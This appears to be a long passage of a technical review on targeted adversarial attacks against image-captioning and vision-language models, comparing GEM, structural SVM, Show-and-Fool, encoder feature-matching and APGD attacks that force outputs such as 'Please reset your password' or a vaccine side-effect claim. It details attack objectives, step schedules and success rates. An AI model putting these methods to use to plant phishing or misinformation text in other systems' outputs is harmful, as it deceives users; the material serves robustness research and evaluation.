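The algorithm first fills the gaps from left to right with the decoder's most probable words. Then it searches for the strongest rival caption, also from left to right. At each fixed position, every word except the target word gets a bonus of ζ on its log-probability. Suppose the target word "over" has a probability of 0.6 and "in" has 0.3, so their log-probabilities are −0.51 and −1.20. With ζ = 1, the bonus raises "in" to −0.20, so the rival caption contains "in". The optimiser changes the pixels to make the target sentence more probable and the rival less probable, and then the algorithm searches for a rival again.

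This continues until each fixed word leads every alternative by 1, the same margin as in Show-and-Fool. The strongest "rival" is then the target sentence itself, so the two log-probabilities cancel and only the penalty on perturbation size remains.

Unlike GEM, the SVM works with one filling at a time. It was also faster, taking an average of 28 seconds to force a complete caption on Show, Attend and Tell, compared with 95 seconds for GEM.

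### Why free words made the attack less reliable

Xu and colleagues tested both algorithms on 1,000 Microsoft COCO validation images. For each image, they chose five target captions at random from those the attacked model had generated for 4,000 other validation images. From each of these 5,000 captions they also made six partial targets, three with one to three free words and three with one to three fixed words. An attack succeeded if every fixed word appeared at its position. They set the penalty λ to 0.1.

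The table gives the results on Show, Attend and Tell. The L2 distortions are on a scale from 0 to 1, so they need doubling before they can be compared with Show-and-Fool's published figures.

| Target | GEM success | GEM distortion | SVM success | SVM distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.3% | 4.28 | 98.1% | 5.17 |
| One free word | 91.5% | 4.50 | 91.3% | 5.46 |
| Two free words | 75.9% | 4.69 | 84.7% | 5.71 |
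| Three free words | 56.0% | 4.86 | 75.3% | 5.87 |
| One fixed word | 89.1% | 3.03 | 85.0% | 5.25 |
| Two fixed words | 86.2% | 3.56 | 73.1% | 5.68 |
| Three fixed words | 89.2% | 3.66 | 70.8% | 5.87 |

GEM forced all but 37 of the 5,000 complete captions, but its success fell to 56.0% when the decoder filled in three of the words. Xu and colleagues explain that each free word adds uncertainty that affects the fixed words after it. A complete target specifies every word before the one being optimised, but with gaps the optimiser has to account for several possible beginnings, and the decoder may produce one that it hasn't accounted for.

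The fall to 56.0% is a failure of the search, since partial captions can't be harder for the model to produce than complete ones. Any image that makes the model output "A bird is flying over a body of water" also satisfies "A bird is _ over a _ of water". Each partial target came from a complete one, and GEM forced the complete ones 99.3% of the time, with less distortion than it needed for the partial ones. An attacker who has a sentence with a few gaps should therefore fill them with plausible words and force the whole sentence.

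The SVM's performance fell less as the number of free words grew, probably because it optimizes for one filling of those words while GEM optimizes for several. The same pattern appeared on SCST, a captioner trained with reinforcement learning, where GEM fell from 99.2% to 51.8% and the SVM from 98.0% to 76.0%. With only one to three fixed words, GEM did better on Show, Attend and Tell, but the SVM did better on SCST in two of the three cases. Xu and colleagues do not call either method better overall, since the results also depend on the parameters λ and ζ.

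Targets with only a few fixed words don't follow the downward trend, because the attack has fewer words to get right. They also need smaller changes to the image, at least with GEM. Much of the true caption can remain. When the only fixed words were "is holding", the model captioned a photograph of a red and white airplane ["A small airplane is holding a red and yellow kite"](#).

### Where the image enters the decoder

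Show and Tell was much harder to attack. GEM forced only 44.0% of complete captions and the SVM 49.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to when the image enters the decoder. Show, Attend and Tell computes each word's probability from a new summary of the image, as *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes, and SCST also receives image features at every step. If the seventh word is wrong, the attack can change the features that feed directly into that step. Show and Tell receives the image only once, before the first word. To correct its seventh word, the attack has to alter what the decoder's memory holds several steps later, and the gradient must travel back through those steps to reach the pixels.

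Under this explanation, words near the end of the caption should be the hardest to force. Xu and colleagues measured success at each of the first seven positions and found that it fell towards the end, both for complete captions and for targets with one fixed word. However, some of this decline would probably occur in any captioner, because one wrong word can cause errors in the words after it.

Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018) found independent evidence that the image matters less as a caption goes on. In *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, they compared four captioners that differed mainly in where the image entered the model, and measured how strongly each word's probability responded to small changes in the image features. In nine-word captions, the response was weaker at the last word than at the second, although the last word was more often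 a noun, and nouns generally depended most on the image. All four designs showed this decline, even one that kept the image out of the recurrent network's memory and supplied it separately for each word. Tanti and colleagues conclude that the earlier words increasingly determine what comes next. Losing visual information from memory adds to the effect in designs that store it there.

Tanti and colleagues' results also complicate Xu and colleagues' explanation. The design that fed the image into the recurrent network with every word responded weakly to the image throughout the caption, so supplying the image repeatedly doesn't by itself make a decoder more sensitive to it. They didn't test attention models or adversarial images, however, so the explanation could still hold for Show, Attend and Tell.

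The captioners in the main comparison also differ in their image encoders as well as their decoders. Show and Tell used Inception-v3, while the other two used ResNet-101, another CNN. More importantly, Chen and colleagues had already forced 95.8% of captions on a different trained copy of Show and Tell, which also received the image only once. Receiving the image only once may make the search harder, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from forcing exact sentences.

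### The rerun of Show-and-Fool

Xu and colleagues criticise the way Chen and colleagues derived their loss from the decoder's logits. The log-probability of a target word is

log p(target) = target logit − log Σ exp(logits of all words)

Chen and colleagues treated the last term, the softmax normaliser, as a constant, but it varies because changing the image changes all the logits. An attack that simply maximises the target logits can therefore make the target words less probable. Suppose the target word's logit is 5 and the only other likely word has a logit of 6. The target has a probability of 0.27. If a perturbation raises the two logits to 8 and 10, the target's logit rises by 3 but its probability falls to 0.12.

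The criticism is correct, but it largely does not apply to the margin loss that Chen and colleagues actually used, because that loss subtracts one logit from another at the same position and the normaliser cancels out. Their log-probability loss does include the full normaliser.

Xu and colleagues also object that the margin loss compares words one position at a time, always assuming that the earlier words match the target caption. Their SVM compares whole captions, including rivals that differ from the target from the first word. Comparing word by word is exactly what the attacker needs under greedy decoding, while comparing whole captions matters more under beam search.

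They then reran Show-and-Fool and their own algorithms on the trained copy of Show and Tell that Chen and colleagues had attacked.

| Method | Exact complete captions | Mean L2 distortion, 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising the target logits | 52.3% | 1.52 |
| Show-and-Fool's margin loss | 65.9% | 1.74 |
| GEM | 71.3% | 2.35 |
| Latent structural SVM | 50.0% | 4.79 |

GEM had the highest success rate, but for complete captions it isn't really a new method. With no gaps to fill, the E step does nothing, and the M step maximises the log-probability of the target caption minus a penalty on the distortion. This is the same objective as Show-and-Fool's log-probability loss. The comparison omits that loss, which had forced 95.4% of captions in the original experiments. The SVM algorithm was meant to improve on the margin loss, but it did worse and needed far more distortion.

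The rerun's success rates are far below the original 95.8% partly because it fixed the trade-off constant, λ, at 1 for every method instead of searching for a value that works, as Show-and-Fool does. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues varied λ on Show, Attend and Tell, and GEM's success rate fell from 99.3% at λ = 0.1 to 94.0% at 1 and 41.3% at 10.

The constant is probably not the whole explanation. A heavier penalty on distortion should produce smaller changes, as it did in that experiment, where the average distortion fell from 4.28 to 0.75. But the rerun's margin attack had a larger average distortion than the original, 1.74 compared with about 1.11 after conversion to the same scale. The two averages aren't quite comparable, since Chen and colleagues included only successful attacks.

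One likely cause is the margin. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 in their main experiments, but Xu and colleagues used 10,000, which they say is the default in the published code. No word can realistically lead by that much, so the optimiser keeps widening the leads of words that are already ahead. This adds distortion and diverts optimisation from the words that are still behind.

The targets also differed, though both teams used generated captions of other validation images, so the style was similar. In the original experiments, every target was a caption that the attacked copy of the model had produced. Xu and colleagues say that the rerun used the 5,000 targets from their main experiments, and those for Show and Tell came from a copy they had trained themselves. If so, the attacked copy might never have generated some of these sentences for any ordinary picture.

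An attack's success rate can differ greatly between trained copies of a model. GEM forced 44.0% of captions on the copy that Xu and colleagues trained and 71.3% on the one from Chen and colleagues, even though λ was ten times higher on the second. The attack on the second copy also kept pixel values valid with the tanh substitution instead of clipping, which may have helped. The rerun is evidence that a success rate for forced captions means little without the attack's settings and the exact model, but Xu and colleagues say it doesn't settle which method is better.

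### Attacks as a test of grammar

Most captions in the training data are active sentences, as are most captions the models write. Xu and colleagues used their attack to test whether the models could also produce passive sentences. They gave GEM two targets, "A frisbee is played by a young boy on the beach" and "A bike is ridden by a man with a dog".

Show, Attend and Tell produced both target sentences exactly. SCST changed the first to "A frisbee is playing with a frisbee on the beach" and the second to "A bike is driving down a street with a dog". In both, SCST kept the target's subject but followed it with its usual active verb form. Show and Tell produced a caption about a man playing frisbee for the first target and one about a dog riding a horse for the second.

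None of the models produced a relative clause when the target caption contained one. For the target "A young boy is playing with a frisbee which is orange on the beach", Show, Attend and Tell and SCST left out "which is orange" and kept the rest, while Show and Tell stopped after "frisbee". For "A toilet that is white in a bathroom with a table", the first two models dropped "that" and turned the clause into an ordinary statement, such as "A toilet is standing in a bathroom with a table".

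A successful attack proves that some image makes the model write the sentence, but a failed attack may only mean that the search missed such an image. Show and Tell's failures are very weak evidence that no such image exists, because GEM also failed on more than half of that model's ordinary captions. SCST's failures are stronger evidence, because GEM forced 99.2% of that model's ordinary captions. Still, two sentences of each type are too few to do more than suggest a limit.

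Xu and colleagues also ran an untargeted attack that made the original caption as improbable as possible. For one picture of a tennis player, the model produced "A girl" followed by the word "green" repeated many times. Another caption read "A woman is holding a dog is playing a blue bird in the water". They take this as a sign that the models hadn't learned grammar very well. At the least, the decoder produces ungrammatical captions when the image features are far from those in its training data.

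Later captioners use a wider range of words. Parekh forced BLIP to write captions of the form "a picture of a …", ending in words that, according to the paper, don't occur in the COCO training captions. The best success rates were 98% for "pillow" and 86% for "dough". The list includes "bottle", which is a COCO object category and so almost certainly does occur in those captions. BLIP had also trained on many other image-text pairs, where it could have learned all these words. The result shows that an attacker isn't limited to the vocabulary of one captioning dataset, but the sentences are too simple to test grammar.

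### Replacing or removing a single word

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) changed one or two chosen words of a correct caption and left the rest alone, for example replacing "stop sign" with "cat sitting". They let the pixels change by any amount but tried to keep the image looking natural. One of their attacks gives a colourisation network a greyscale version of a photograph and adjusts the colour hints that guide it until the captioning model produces the target caption. The other blends in texture from a second picture. The changes can be large and plainly visible, but a viewer who hasn't seen the original may not suspect anything.

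*Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal* (2020) presents *Show, Mask, and Tell*, a method that makes a captioner leave out a chosen word while still describing everything else. Its loss has one term that penalizes the target word, one that keeps the rest of the caption accurate and one that filters the noise added to the image. On two captioners, it removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words and kept 97.3% and 97.4% of the captioning accuracy. Removing a word is easier than forcing one, because many different captions can leave it out. It may also be harder to detect. "A truck of water" would make most readers suspicious, but a blind reader cannot tell that an otherwise accurate caption has left out a car.

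## Attacks through the image encoder alone, 2021 to 2026

Some attacks need only the image encoder, unlike those of Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. The attacker chooses a target picture instead of a target caption, then alters the source image until the encoder gives it nearly the same features as the target picture. The decoder receives only those features, so its caption describes the target picture.

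### Matching the features of another picture

The idea is older than attacks on captioners. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that very small changes to an image can make its internal features in a neural network mimic those of a different picture. Write E(x) for the features that the encoder computes from image x, and t for the target picture. The attacker then solves

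minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖₂², with no entry of δ larger than ε in magnitude

The attack computes E(t) once, then adjusts the pixels step by step, as the attacks on whole models do, and cuts back any change that exceeds ε. Some versions use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths.

The attacker must know the encoder's weights and which layer's output goes to the decoder, but not the decoder's weights, its vocabulary or the prompt. If the altered picture and the target picture had identical features, greedy decoding would produce the same caption for both. In practice a small difference remains, and it can change a word when another word is almost as probable. For example, if the decoder gives "sitting" a probability of 0.40 and "standing" 0.38 for the target picture, the difference may reverse their order. The caption then keeps most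 of its meaning but fails an exact-match test.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack whose target can be any feature vector the attacker specifies, not just one taken from a picture. For CLIP, text can supply that vector, because CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space. The attacks in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) change how well an image matches phrases of the form "a photo of a …". Text is probably a weaker target for captioning, though. CLIP summarises a phrase in one vector, while the language model in LLaVA receives a separate vector for each of several hundred patches of the image, so an attack can match the phrase's vector and leave much of the patch information unchanged.

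### Why fooling the label had not been enough

In 2018, Chen and colleagues found that attacking the encoder's class label rarely changed the caption to match the new label. This is consistent with the success of feature matching, because an attack can produce a wrong label with only a small change to the 2,048 numbers that represent a picture in Inception-v3.

*FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) reconstructed pictures from the deep features of images whose labels an attack had changed, and found that the features still held high-level information about the original images. A decoder that read those features could therefore still describe the originals. Feature matching, if it succeeds, leaves none of this information because it has to change all 2,048 numbers, or about 100,000 for a version of Show, Attend and Tell that reads a 14-by-14 grid with 512 numbers in each cell.

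### Exact captions without the decoder

Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, used feature matching to force exact captions. For each of 1,000 Microsoft COCO images, they tried to make another picture produce the same caption. Starting from a blank image, they succeeded for 74.0% of captions on Show and Tell and 81.0% on Show, Attend and Tell, but the resulting images looked like noise. In a second version, they started from a photograph of a container of food and took fewer, smaller steps so the photograph stayed recognisable. They also ran the earlier attacks, which use the decoder, from the same photograph.

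| Captioner | Attack | Exact match | Seconds per image | Typical change, in 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | Encoder only | 56.9% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Show and Tell | Show-and-Fool | 95.1% | 177.9 | 0.6 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | Encoder only | 50.3% | 7.8 | 13 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | GEM | 77.1% | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | Latent structural SVM | 82.1% | 18.7 | 2.0 |

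The last column converts the published signal-to-noise ratios into root-mean-square changes. On Show and Tell, the encoder-only attack changed the picture about 27 times as much as Show-and-Fool did and still forced far fewer captions. The changes were larger partly because the attack's objective doesn't penalize their size. Chaturvedi and Garain also point out that an attacker with the decoder can stop as soon as the target caption appears, whereas an encoder-only attacker never sees a caption and so has to keep going.

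The attack depends heavily on having the right encoder. The two captioners used different CNNs, and when Show, Attend and Tell was given the 1,000 images made for Show and Tell, it produced only 15 different captions, all of which fit the photograph of food. Training the captioners had also changed their encoders' weights. The attack succeeded less often when Chaturvedi and Garain used the public weights from before that training, so an attacker who downloads a standard encoder may not have the exact one they need.

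Ordinary CNNs discard information, so very different pictures can end up with the same features. Chaturvedi and Garain showed that the attack also works on i-RevNet, an image classifier whose features determine the picture completely. With changes of at most 2/255, the altered image got the target picture's label in 86 of 100 cases, and with 10/255 in all 100. The attack needed only a near match in features, and i-RevNet gave similar features to pictures that looked nothing alike.

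### A network that generates the perturbation

Two years later, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, described their attack as the first on captioners through the encoder alone. *Mimic and Fool* has a better claim to that, but they added a different way of finding the perturbation. They trained a generator, a neural network that turns a fixed pattern of random numbers into a perturbation. In each training step they

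1. scaled the generator's output and added it to a source image,
2. passed the result and the target picture through a pre-trained CNN, cut off at the layer that feeds the decoder,
3. used the squared distance between the two sets of features to correct the altered image, and
4. trained the generator to produce the corrected perturbation.

Aafaq and colleagues call their method a generative adversarial network (GAN), but where an ordinary GAN has a second network that learns to tell the generator's output from real data, theirs uses an existing image classifier to measure distances. They trained a generator on images of one source class, such as dogs, with a single target picture from another class. Because the generator's input pattern never changes, the trained generator should produce the same perturbation for every source image. If so, the result is a universal perturbation for that class,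 which is harder to find than a separate perturbation for each image.

They counted exact matches with the target picture's caption, and also captions that scored above a threshold on METEOR, a measure of word overlap that accepts synonyms.

| ε | Show and Tell, exact | Show and Tell, METEOR above 0.15 | Show, Attend and Tell, exact | Show, Attend and Tell, METEOR above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
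| 0.05 | 31.9% | 71.3% | 39.3% | 74.6% |
| 0.1 | 47.7% | 79.2% | 49.7% | 82.3% |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 84.6% | 57.2% | 88.4% |
| 0.3 | 64.1% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 95.3% |

Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.3 would allow each colour value to change by 38 steps on the 8-bit scale. Aafaq and colleagues report average distortions far smaller than such a limit permits, so it is hard to say how visible the changes were.

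The METEOR threshold of 0.15 is lenient. In another of their experiments, the attack pulled captions away from the picture, and these captions still averaged 0.10 to 0.14 against the reference captions, so the threshold is not much higher than a wrong caption's score. However, one of their failures was "a dog looking around with open mouth" for a target picture of a dog sitting next to a bottle. The share of captions with roughly the right meaning probably lies between the two columns, but neither score measures it.

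For keywords, Aafaq and colleagues looked only at failed attacks. They counted a word as a keyword if it appeared both in the target caption and among the classifier's top three labels for the target picture. At ε = 0.05, 93.7% of the captions from failed attacks contained at least one keyword and 88.4% contained three. The second figure is surprisingly high, since few captions name three of a classifier's labels. The attacker also didn't choose the keywords, so the experiment doesn't show that an encoder-only attack can insert chosen words, as Show-and-Fool could.

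Aafaq and colleagues compare their method's 66.7% with 22.4% and 34.5% for the label attacks of 2018, and say that all three figures are for Show and Tell. However, their own results list 66.7% for Show, Attend and Tell and 64.1% for Show and Tell. The comparison at their smallest budget is more informative. There, 31.9% of captions matched exactly at an average distortion of 1.76, while Carlini and Wagner's attack on the label got a single related word into 22.4% of captions at a distortion of 2.87. Matching the features did better on a much stricter test, although the images and trained models differed.

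GEM forced fewer than half of its target captions on Show and Tell but nearly all of them on Show, Attend and Tell. With the encoder-only attack, the gap between the two models was only 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Aafaq and colleagues explain that their gradients never pass through the decoder, so how long the decoder has to remember the image makes no difference. This supports the view that GEM often failed on Show and Tell because of its search method, not because the model couldn't be made to write the captions.

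Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, also trained a generator, but for an untargeted attack. One of its three losses pushes the image's features away from the original ones, which can change the caption but doesn't let the attacker choose the new one. The other two losses use captions, and one of them needs the decoder's output, so training the generator takes more than the encoder. Used alone, the feature loss did the least damage, lowering CIDEr on the Flickr30k dataset from 0.472 to 0.350. Each of the other two alone lowered it to 0.273 and 0.268, and all three together lowered it to 0.224. The generator's perturbations also worked better than Show-and-Fool's on captioners it had not seen in training. The most useful result for targeted attacks is the generator's speed. Once trained, it needed half a second per image, against 44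 seconds for Show-and-Fool.

### The return of the idea with shared encoders

Feature matching carried over from CNNs to vision transformers. In *I See Dead People*, Lapid and Sipper (2023) attacked ViT-GPT2, a popular public captioning model, by altering an image to maximise the cosine similarity between its features and those of a target picture. They write that the model often produced the exact target caption, but they give no count. Their score measures how well the caption fits the original image, so it can show that the caption changed but not that it matched the target.

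Larger vision-language models gave attackers a stronger reason to ignore the decoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, from August 2026, covers four models whose encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. Its attack takes 50 steps to minimise the mean squared difference between the features of the altered image and those of the target picture. On Qwen2.5-VL this took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen share an encoder, so a perturbation computed on the small model might also work on the large one, but the paper tested each model only on images made with its own encoder.

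The test used 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet pictures. Each model described the altered image in one sentence, and a small language model judged whether the sentence had the same main idea, object or action as the description of the target picture.

| Budget | In 8-bit steps | Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | FastVLM-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 41.2% | 26.4% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
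| 0.10 | 26 | 47.1% | 27.7% | 20.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 25.0% | 1.6% |

These rates are low for such large perturbation budgets. Even the smallest budget is three times 4/255, a size that Schlarmann and colleagues think an attentive viewer could notice. An untargeted version of the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, so the perturbations did affect the decoder. It was harder to move an image's features to a chosen target than to move them away from the original.

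The successes reported for Phi-3.5-Vision may all be chance matches. ImageNet's usual thousand categories include more than a hundred dog breeds, so over 1% of random pairs would show two dogs and might pass the judge without any attack. The paper treats Phi as unusually robust, but even a robust encoder should become at least slightly easier to attack when the budget grows fourfold. The attack may instead have matched the wrong features, since some models expose only certain layers and the attack had to be adapted to each one.

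### Forcing a meaning and forcing a string

All these attacks need a target that the encoder can represent. With a picture of an ambulance as the target, an attack can make a model describe a tank as an ambulance, as one did on Granite-Vision. If the attacker wants the model to output "visit www.example.com", it isn't clear what picture to use. A photograph of a sign with that address might lead the model to describe the sign.

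The exact matches on Show and Tell don't remove this limit, because in those experiments the attacker chose a target picture and used whatever caption the model wrote for it as the target. The 2026 experiments tested only whether the output matched the target's meaning. In *Ask, Attend, Attack*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) also consider targeted attacks with partial access to the model limited, because they lose some of the target's meaning.

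In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) come closest to testing whether features can transmit a chosen string. They first used full access to several open models to create an image intended to make the models write a chosen phrase, with no limit on how the image looked. They then used an existing network to convert that image's CLIP features into a perturbation of at most 16/255, which they added to ordinary photographs and screenshots. They tried seven phrases, including a web address and an email address, on four models and collected 6,615 replies to harmless questions.

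A language model rated 46.6% of the replies as substantially different from those for the clean images. Only 50 replies contained anything related to the target phrase, and only two contained the phrase or something very close to it. In the example that Liu and Lao show, the model was asked to extract the text from a screenshot of code, and its reply included "http://www.example.com". Some other replies kept only the general subject of the target phrase, with "account number" in place of "card number" or a shipping company's email address in place of the attacker's.

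One of the four models, BLIP-2, gave no measurably different reply in 2,205 trials. Noise of this size would normally change at least a few words, so the result may indicate a fault in the set-up. Without BLIP-2, the two near-exact replies are still only 0.05% of the total. The conversion network may be largely responsible for the low success rate, as Liu and Lao acknowledge. Its makers trained it on COCO photographs, and a network trained directly on written phrases might preserve more of them.

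Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, tried to force the caption "A coconut." on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first through the encoder alone and then through the whole model. "Coconut" appeared in the captions for 38 of 200 images, but they report no exact matches. They conclude that the decoder resists features changed by the attack, but their central measurement is hard to believe. "Coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th in the vocabulary as the next word after "A" for all 200 images, with and without the attack. Different photographs should give at least slightly different ranks, so the calculation probably left the image out. The 38 keyword hits don't depend on that calculation because they came from captions the model generated freely, but they aren't evidence about encoder-only access because the second stage of the attack used the decoder.

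In principle, an attacker could aim at a feature vector that no real picture produces but that makes the decoder write a web address. To find such a vector, they would have to know how the decoder responds to different vectors, and they can't learn that from the encoder alone.

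## Exact captions from a Flamingo-style model, 2023

In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein used white-box access to make OpenFlamingo output sentences that no one would use to describe a picture, such as "Please reset your password". Earlier attacks on complete captioning models had mostly used as targets captions that a model had already generated for other images.

### A language model as the decoder

*OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) describes an open version of Flamingo built from publicly available components. Schlarmann and Hein attacked the nine-billion-parameter version, which uses CLIP's vision transformer as its image encoder and MPT-7B, an open language model from MosaicML, as its decoder. Gao and colleagues froze both and trained little more than the layers that connect them.

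The first of these connecting parts, called a resampler, condenses the encoder's features into a small set of image vectors. The second is a series of cross-attention layers, one for every fourth layer of the language model, which bring the image vectors into the text processing. At each text position, a cross-attention layer computes a query vector from the text so far, and a key vector and a value vector from each image vector. Leaving out scaling factors, the weight of image vector i is

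aᵢ = exp(query · keyᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(query · keyⱼ)

and the layer adds the weighted sum Σ aᵢ · valueᵢ to the text's internal representation. A perturbation of the pixels alters the keys and the values, so it can change both which parts of the image count and what they contribute.

This design gives an attacker advantages that Show and Tell did not. The decoder can access the image at every word, as in Show, Attend and Tell. It also writes in pieces of words learned from general text, so its vocabulary covers passwords and web addresses as well as dogs and frisbees. The encoder is an unmodified copy of the public CLIP, whereas training had altered the encoders of the captioners that Chaturvedi and Garain attacked.

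OpenFlamingo can learn a task from examples in its prompt. For captioning, each example consists of an image, the word "Output:" and a caption. The prompt ends with the image to be captioned, called the query image, and another "Output:", after which the model writes a caption. Gao and colleagues measured a CIDEr score of 89.0 on COCO with four examples, compared with 79.5 when the prompt contained two sample captions but no example images, as in Flamingo.

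### The targeted objective

Write q for the query image, c for the example images, z for the text of the prompt and w₁, …, wₙ for the target caption. Schlarmann and Hein look for perturbations δq and δc that

minimise −[log p(w₁ | z, q + δq, c + δc) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, z, q + δq, c + δc)]

with no entry of δq larger than εq in magnitude, and no entry of δc larger than εc. Setting εc to zero leaves the example images clean. The text z never changes.

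This is the log-probability loss from Show-and-Fool, conditioned on more inputs. The fixed limit on the size of the change replaces Show-and-Fool's penalty, so the attacker no longer has to search for the constant that balances the penalty against the loss.

### Auto-PGD step by step

The usual way to solve such a problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the pixels in the helpful direction and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Its step size stays fixed, and a poor choice can make a vulnerable model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD) to remove that choice. The user sets only the number of iterations. To force a caption, APGD does the following in each iteration:

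1. It computes whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the target caption more probable, and moves the value by the step size η in that direction.
2. It clips the result to the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range, which gives a trial image.
3. It moves the current image 75% of the way to the trial image, adds 25% of the previous iteration's move, and clips again.
4. It stores the new image if the target caption is more probable than for any earlier one.

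At certain checkpoints, the attack also halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint made the target more probable, or if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best result has not improved since. After halving η, it restarts from the best image so far.

The checkpoints come after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the iterations. In a run of 500, the first two are at iterations 110 and 205. The attack explores the allowed changes widely with large steps during the long first stretch, then refines the best one with smaller steps.

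Croce and Hein start with η = 2ε, but Schlarmann and Hein found that starting at ε made their attacks stronger. Suppose the budget is one 8-bit step and the first iteration raises a colour value by 1. If the gradient then reverses, a step size of 1 gives a trial value of 0, and the next value is

1 + 0.75 × (0 − 1) + 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

With a step size of 2, the trial value would be −1 and the next value −0.25, so a single reversal would cancel the first move. The smaller step may have worked better because many words in a target sentence must rank first at once, and large changes that help one word may undo another.

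At a budget of 1/255, rounding to whole steps means each colour value can only go down one step, stay the same or go up one step. Schlarmann and Hein don't mention rounding, so some of their forced captions might fail once the images are saved, as with Show-and-Fool.

### How success depends on computation

Schlarmann and Hein varied the number of iterations on 100 COCO images, with a budget of 1/255 and no example images.

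| APGD iterations | Outputs containing the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 500 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 83% |

The paper doesn't name the target caption for this test, but it was almost certainly "Please reset your password", which had a similar success rate in the larger test with 500 iterations. With only 100 images, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 90%, but the rise from 0% to 83% is far too large to be chance.

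Ten iterations were enough to badly degrade captions in untargeted attacks, but they never produced the target caption in targeted ones. A tester who stopped at ten would conclude that the model resists targeted attacks at 1/255, and even after 100 iterations it would look fairly safe. The number of images on which the attack failed was still falling at the end, from 31 at 1,000 iterations to 17 at 5,000, so there is little reason to think that those 17 images were immune.

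Each row comes from a separate run because APGD spaces its checkpoints according to the total number of iterations. On image classifiers, Croce and Hein found that longer runs progress more slowly at first but end with a better result. The success rate 500 iterations into a 5,000-iteration run might therefore be lower than the 56% in the table.

Show-and-Fool could run 5,000 steps per image in about three minutes because Show and Tell is a small model. On OpenFlamingo, each step requires a forward and backward pass through a nine-billion-parameter model. Schlarmann and Hein used 500 iterations for their larger tests because they lacked the compute for more, and they expect that longer runs would succeed more often. The success rates below therefore probably underestimate what an attacker could achieve with more iterations.

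### A short target and a long one

The experiments used two target captions on COCO images. The table gives the results after 500 iterations, with no example images given to the model. An attack counts as successful if the model's output contains the target caption.

| Target | Success at 1/255 | BLEU-4 at 1/255 | Success at 4/255 | BLEU-4 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 51.5 | 100% | 100 |
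| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 10.0 | 83.8% | 89.6 |

BLEU-4 ranges from 0 to 100 here. Schlarmann and Hein shortened each output to the length of the target before scoring it. BLEU-4 and the success rate are close for the password sentence, which therefore suggests that the sentence nearly always came first in the output. For the vaccination sentence, BLEU-4 is higher than the success rate, so some failed attacks produced part of the target. If the score is an average over images and each success scored 100, the failures at 4/255 averaged about 35.

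Schlarmann and Hein attribute the difference between the targets to length. The vaccination sentence has eight words and the password sentence has four, and the attacker has to force every word of the target sentence with a single perturbation.

A rough calculation suggests that length may not be the only reason. Suppose the attack forces each word independently with the same probability. A success rate of 51.7% on four words then implies about 85% per word, and an eight-word sentence should succeed 27% of the time. The actual rate was 4.0%. However, the calculation overestimates success on long sentences because all the words depend on the same pixels. A change that makes "severe" more likely may make "vaccination" less likely, and such conflicts should be more common in longer targets.

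The other possible explanation is that the targets differed in how likely their words were before the attack. "Please reset your password" is a stock phrase on websites and in emails. Once the model has written "Please reset", "your password" follows almost automatically, so the attack mainly has to force the first two words. The vaccination sentence begins like an ordinary caption, but many verbs are likelier than "suffers" after "A person", and the model could stop after "side effects". It looks much more like a caption than the password sentence does, so looking like a caption evidently wasn't enough to make a target easy.

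Testing only two sentences cannot separate the effect of length from that of likelihood. A better test would use likely and unlikely targets of the same length and report the probability the model assigned to each before the attack.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, come closer to isolating length. They attacked InternVL-2.5, a newer open model, to make it write lists of unrelated words beginning "apple chair river happy walk". More than 90% of the attacks using lists of up to 60 words reproduced the list exactly, and the rate fell as the lists grew towards 100 words. The lists are equally incoherent at every length, so length itself probably explains the drop. But their usual perturbation budget is 16/255, which was large enough to force even long, very improbable strings.

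### Clean examples did not protect the model

Example images with accurate captions might make the attack harder, because each of the four shows the model that its output should describe the picture. Schlarmann and Hein tested this by perturbing first only the query image and then all five images.

| Target and budget | No example images | Four examples, query image attacked | Four examples, all images attacked |
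|---|---|---|---|
| Password, 1/255 | 51.7% | 53.2% | 86.0% |
| Password, 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vaccination, 1/255 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| Vaccination, 4/255 | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

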